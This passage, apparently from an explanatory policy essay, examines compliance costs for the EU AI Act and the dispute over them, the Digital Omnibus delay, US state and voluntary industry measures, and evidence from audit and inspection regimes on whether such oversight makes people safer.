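Wanting "more" does not imply wanting a third, because someone who thought safety should rise from 2% of research to 4% would give the same answer as someone who agreed with Bengio and colleagues. None of the questions asked what respondents would give up in return, such as faster progress in their own field.

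### What the EU requires, and what it costs

Legal compliance, unlike a company's safety budget, is not optional. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI that screens job applicants, decides who gets credit, marks exams or helps the police, as well as AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. The classification depends mainly on a system's intended use, so a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone asks it about chest pain.

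The Commission hired consultants to estimate the cost of compliance before it proposed the law. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) bases its calculations on an average system that costs €170,000 to develop. Its estimates cover an earlier list of requirements, which had no separate item for risk management.

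| Duty | What the developer pays for | Estimate per system |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Staff to identify likely harms, test the measures against them and repeat this as the system changes | None |
| Data quality | Finding representative data, correcting errors and checking for bias | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | Writing technical documents and building automatic logs | €4,390 |
| Information for users | Instructions that explain the system's limits | €3,627 |
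| Human oversight | Controls that let a person overrule or stop the system, and that person's time | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Testing, security work and retesting after changes | €10,733 |
| **Total** | | **€29,277** |

The total is about 17% of the cost of developing the system. A developer also needs a quality management system, a set of procedures that assign responsibility for each of these tasks. Renda and colleagues estimated that a new one would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain.

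The Commission used lower figures when it published its proposal. It expected developers to pay €6,000–7,000 to meet the requirements for an average system, plus €3,000–7,500 to verify compliance. Organisations using the system would pay €5,000–8,000 a year for human oversight.

### The dispute over the estimates

In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) gave a far higher estimate, that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. He estimated that a business with annual sales of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system and lose 40% of its profit. Mueller wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies.

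Laurer, Renda and Yeung, three of the researchers behind the original study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that these figures were based on a misuse of their work. The 17% applied only to a developer that had done none of what the law requires, although many developers already test their products and keep records. It also applied only to high-risk systems, which the researchers expected to make up 5–15% of all AI systems. If 10% of AI investment went to such systems, a 17% increase in their cost would add 1.7% to the cost of AI as a whole.

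They were right about the €31 billion, but the €400,000 is less far-fetched. It nearly equals the highest estimate for setting up a quality management system and maintaining it for a year (€330,000 + €71,400). A small company with no such system could face a bill of that size, though most companies would not.

The share of systems that count as high-risk could also be higher than the Commission assumed. In a 2022 survey of 113 European AI start-ups by appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, about a third expected their products to be high-risk. The start-ups could be wrong or have reason to exaggerate. In a later study of 106 business systems, appliedAI's own reviewers classified 18% as high-risk and could not classify another 40%, so companies with systems in that group would first have to pay a lawyer to find out whether the law applies.

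Both sides may have underestimated the cost of doing the work well in medicine. In the earlier hospital example, a nurse's check cost $3 an answer. At about €3 a check, the €10,733 for accuracy and robustness would pay for checking fewer than 3,600 answers. If the nurses found no severe errors, the developer could be confident only that such errors occurred in fewer than about one in 1,200 answers, while the hospital's limit was one in 100,000. The Commission's highest figure for human oversight, €8,000 a year, would pay for about seven checks a day.

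Newer figures mostly concern savings. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending some simplified rules, including shorter technical documents, to somewhat larger companies. It expected this to save at least €225 million a year. This figure is also a forecast, because the duties on high-risk systems had not yet begun, so no one could measure what companies had spent on them.

### A small firm and a large one

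A quality management system costs much the same whether a company sells one product or 20, so the cost per product depends heavily on the company's size. The table below uses Renda and colleagues' estimates and the Commission's highest figure for verification. To avoid exaggerating the difference, it uses the lowest estimate for a new quality management system for the small firm and the highest for the large firm.

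| First-year cost per system | Small firm, one system | Small firm that already has quality management | Large firm, 20 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| New quality management system | €193,000 | €0 | €16,500 |
| Meeting the requirements | €29,277 | €29,277 | €29,277 |
| Verification | €7,500 | €7,500 | €7,500 |
| **Total** | **€229,777** | **€36,777** | **€53,277** |
| Share of a €170,000 development cost | 135% | 22% | 31% |

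Compliance would more than double the small firm's cost of bringing its product to market. Maintenance would then add €71,400 a year, compared with €3,570 for each of the large firm's systems. The law might therefore protect large companies from new competitors, even if it makes the products safer.

A small firm that already makes medical devices is in a much better position, because device law also requires quality management. The Act lets small companies scale these procedures to their size and gives the smallest ones a simplified version, so €193,000 may be too high for a firm with five employees. But verification could cost considerably more than €7,500 for devices that need an outside assessment.

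### The delay

Most high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The main argument for waiting was that the technical standards were late. The Act sets general goals, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leaves the detail to European standards bodies. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies. Without them, each company would have to pay lawyers and engineers to guess what regulators would accept, and might have to redo the work once the standards appeared. Some countries also had not yet chosen authorities to enforce the rules.

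Digital rights groups such as EDRi opposed the delay. People unfairly rejected for a job or loan by an AI system will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection, although discrimination and data protection laws still apply. The delay also puts companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage, because their rivals can put off the expense. It may leave a lasting gap in protection, because the Act largely exempts systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A later start lets more systems qualify.

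Postponing a compliance cost saves much less than removing it. At an interest rate of 5%, paying €229,777 sixteen months later saves the small firm the equivalent of about €14,500. The delay therefore makes economic sense mainly if better standards make the work less expensive or more effective. If the standards are late again, companies will have gained little and the public will have waited without any benefit.

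### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois has chosen a narrower approach with SB 315, which requires outside audits of companies that develop the most powerful models. A few very large developers can pay for audits more easily than thousands of smaller firms can each build a compliance department, and one audit can benefit everyone who uses the model. Outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research have already found a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. But auditing a developer cannot show whether a particular clinic has set up its assistant properly.

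Anthropic has been circulating a draft federal bill that would override most of the main AI laws in Illinois, California and New York, according to Wiblin in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. The bill would stop states from requiring independent evaluations, published safety plans or incident reports. The federal government could stop a model's training only by proving an imminent risk to a single court in Washington, and each order would expire after 45 days.

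Wiblin is campaigning for more pressure on AI companies, and he was working from a leaked draft that could change. Companies have a reasonable case for one national rule instead of many state ones. But the terms Wiblin describes fit badly with Amodei's November essay, which called for mandatory outside testing and for regulators who could block a model's training if the risk were unacceptable.

The White House accord of September 2026 costs companies even less. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI promised to police themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the agreement, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is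 voluntary, and a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Engineers at these companies know the systems better than most officials do and could write useful standards faster than the European bodies have. Still, OpenAI's 20% promise is a reason to be wary of commitments that outsiders can't measure or enforce.

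### When compliance makes people safer

Some of the duties the EU imposes address failures that have already happened. A requirement to retest a system after a substantial change could have caught the quantised model whose refusals fell by 68 points, and such a retest cost about $1.25. Automatic logs would let a hospital find every patient who received the same wrong advice. The benefit is less obvious when a developer can satisfy a duty by describing its procedures, whether or not anyone follows them.

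New York City's experience shows how little an audit requirement can achieve. Since 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law.

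Enforcement was weak too. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The comptroller's own auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17.

California's workplace safety agency chose some businesses for inspection at random, which allowed a fair comparison with similar businesses that it did not inspect. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected businesses and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, 2012). AI inspections might achieve less, because a rare error in a language model is harder to spot than a missing guard on a machine.

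Surgery is a closer comparison, because hospitals in different places adopted similar checklists with different results. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a safety checklist at eight hospitals around the world and trained the surgical teams. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%. Ontario later encouraged all its hospitals to adopt checklists and required them to report their use publicly. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied 101 of these hospitals and found that deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change that could be due to chance.

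Neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use the checklist, and Ontario's death rate was already low. But the contrast resembles what happened at Penda's clinics, where clinicians left far fewer warnings unresolved after Penda began coaching them. Tom's Hardware reports a related argument from David Robinson, who led safety transparency work at OpenAI before he resigned. He thinks the company tends to fix problems only after they appear and should learn from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering. That is one former employee's opinion, but it suggests that regulators should check how staff respond to warnings, as well as whether the company has a written procedure for them.
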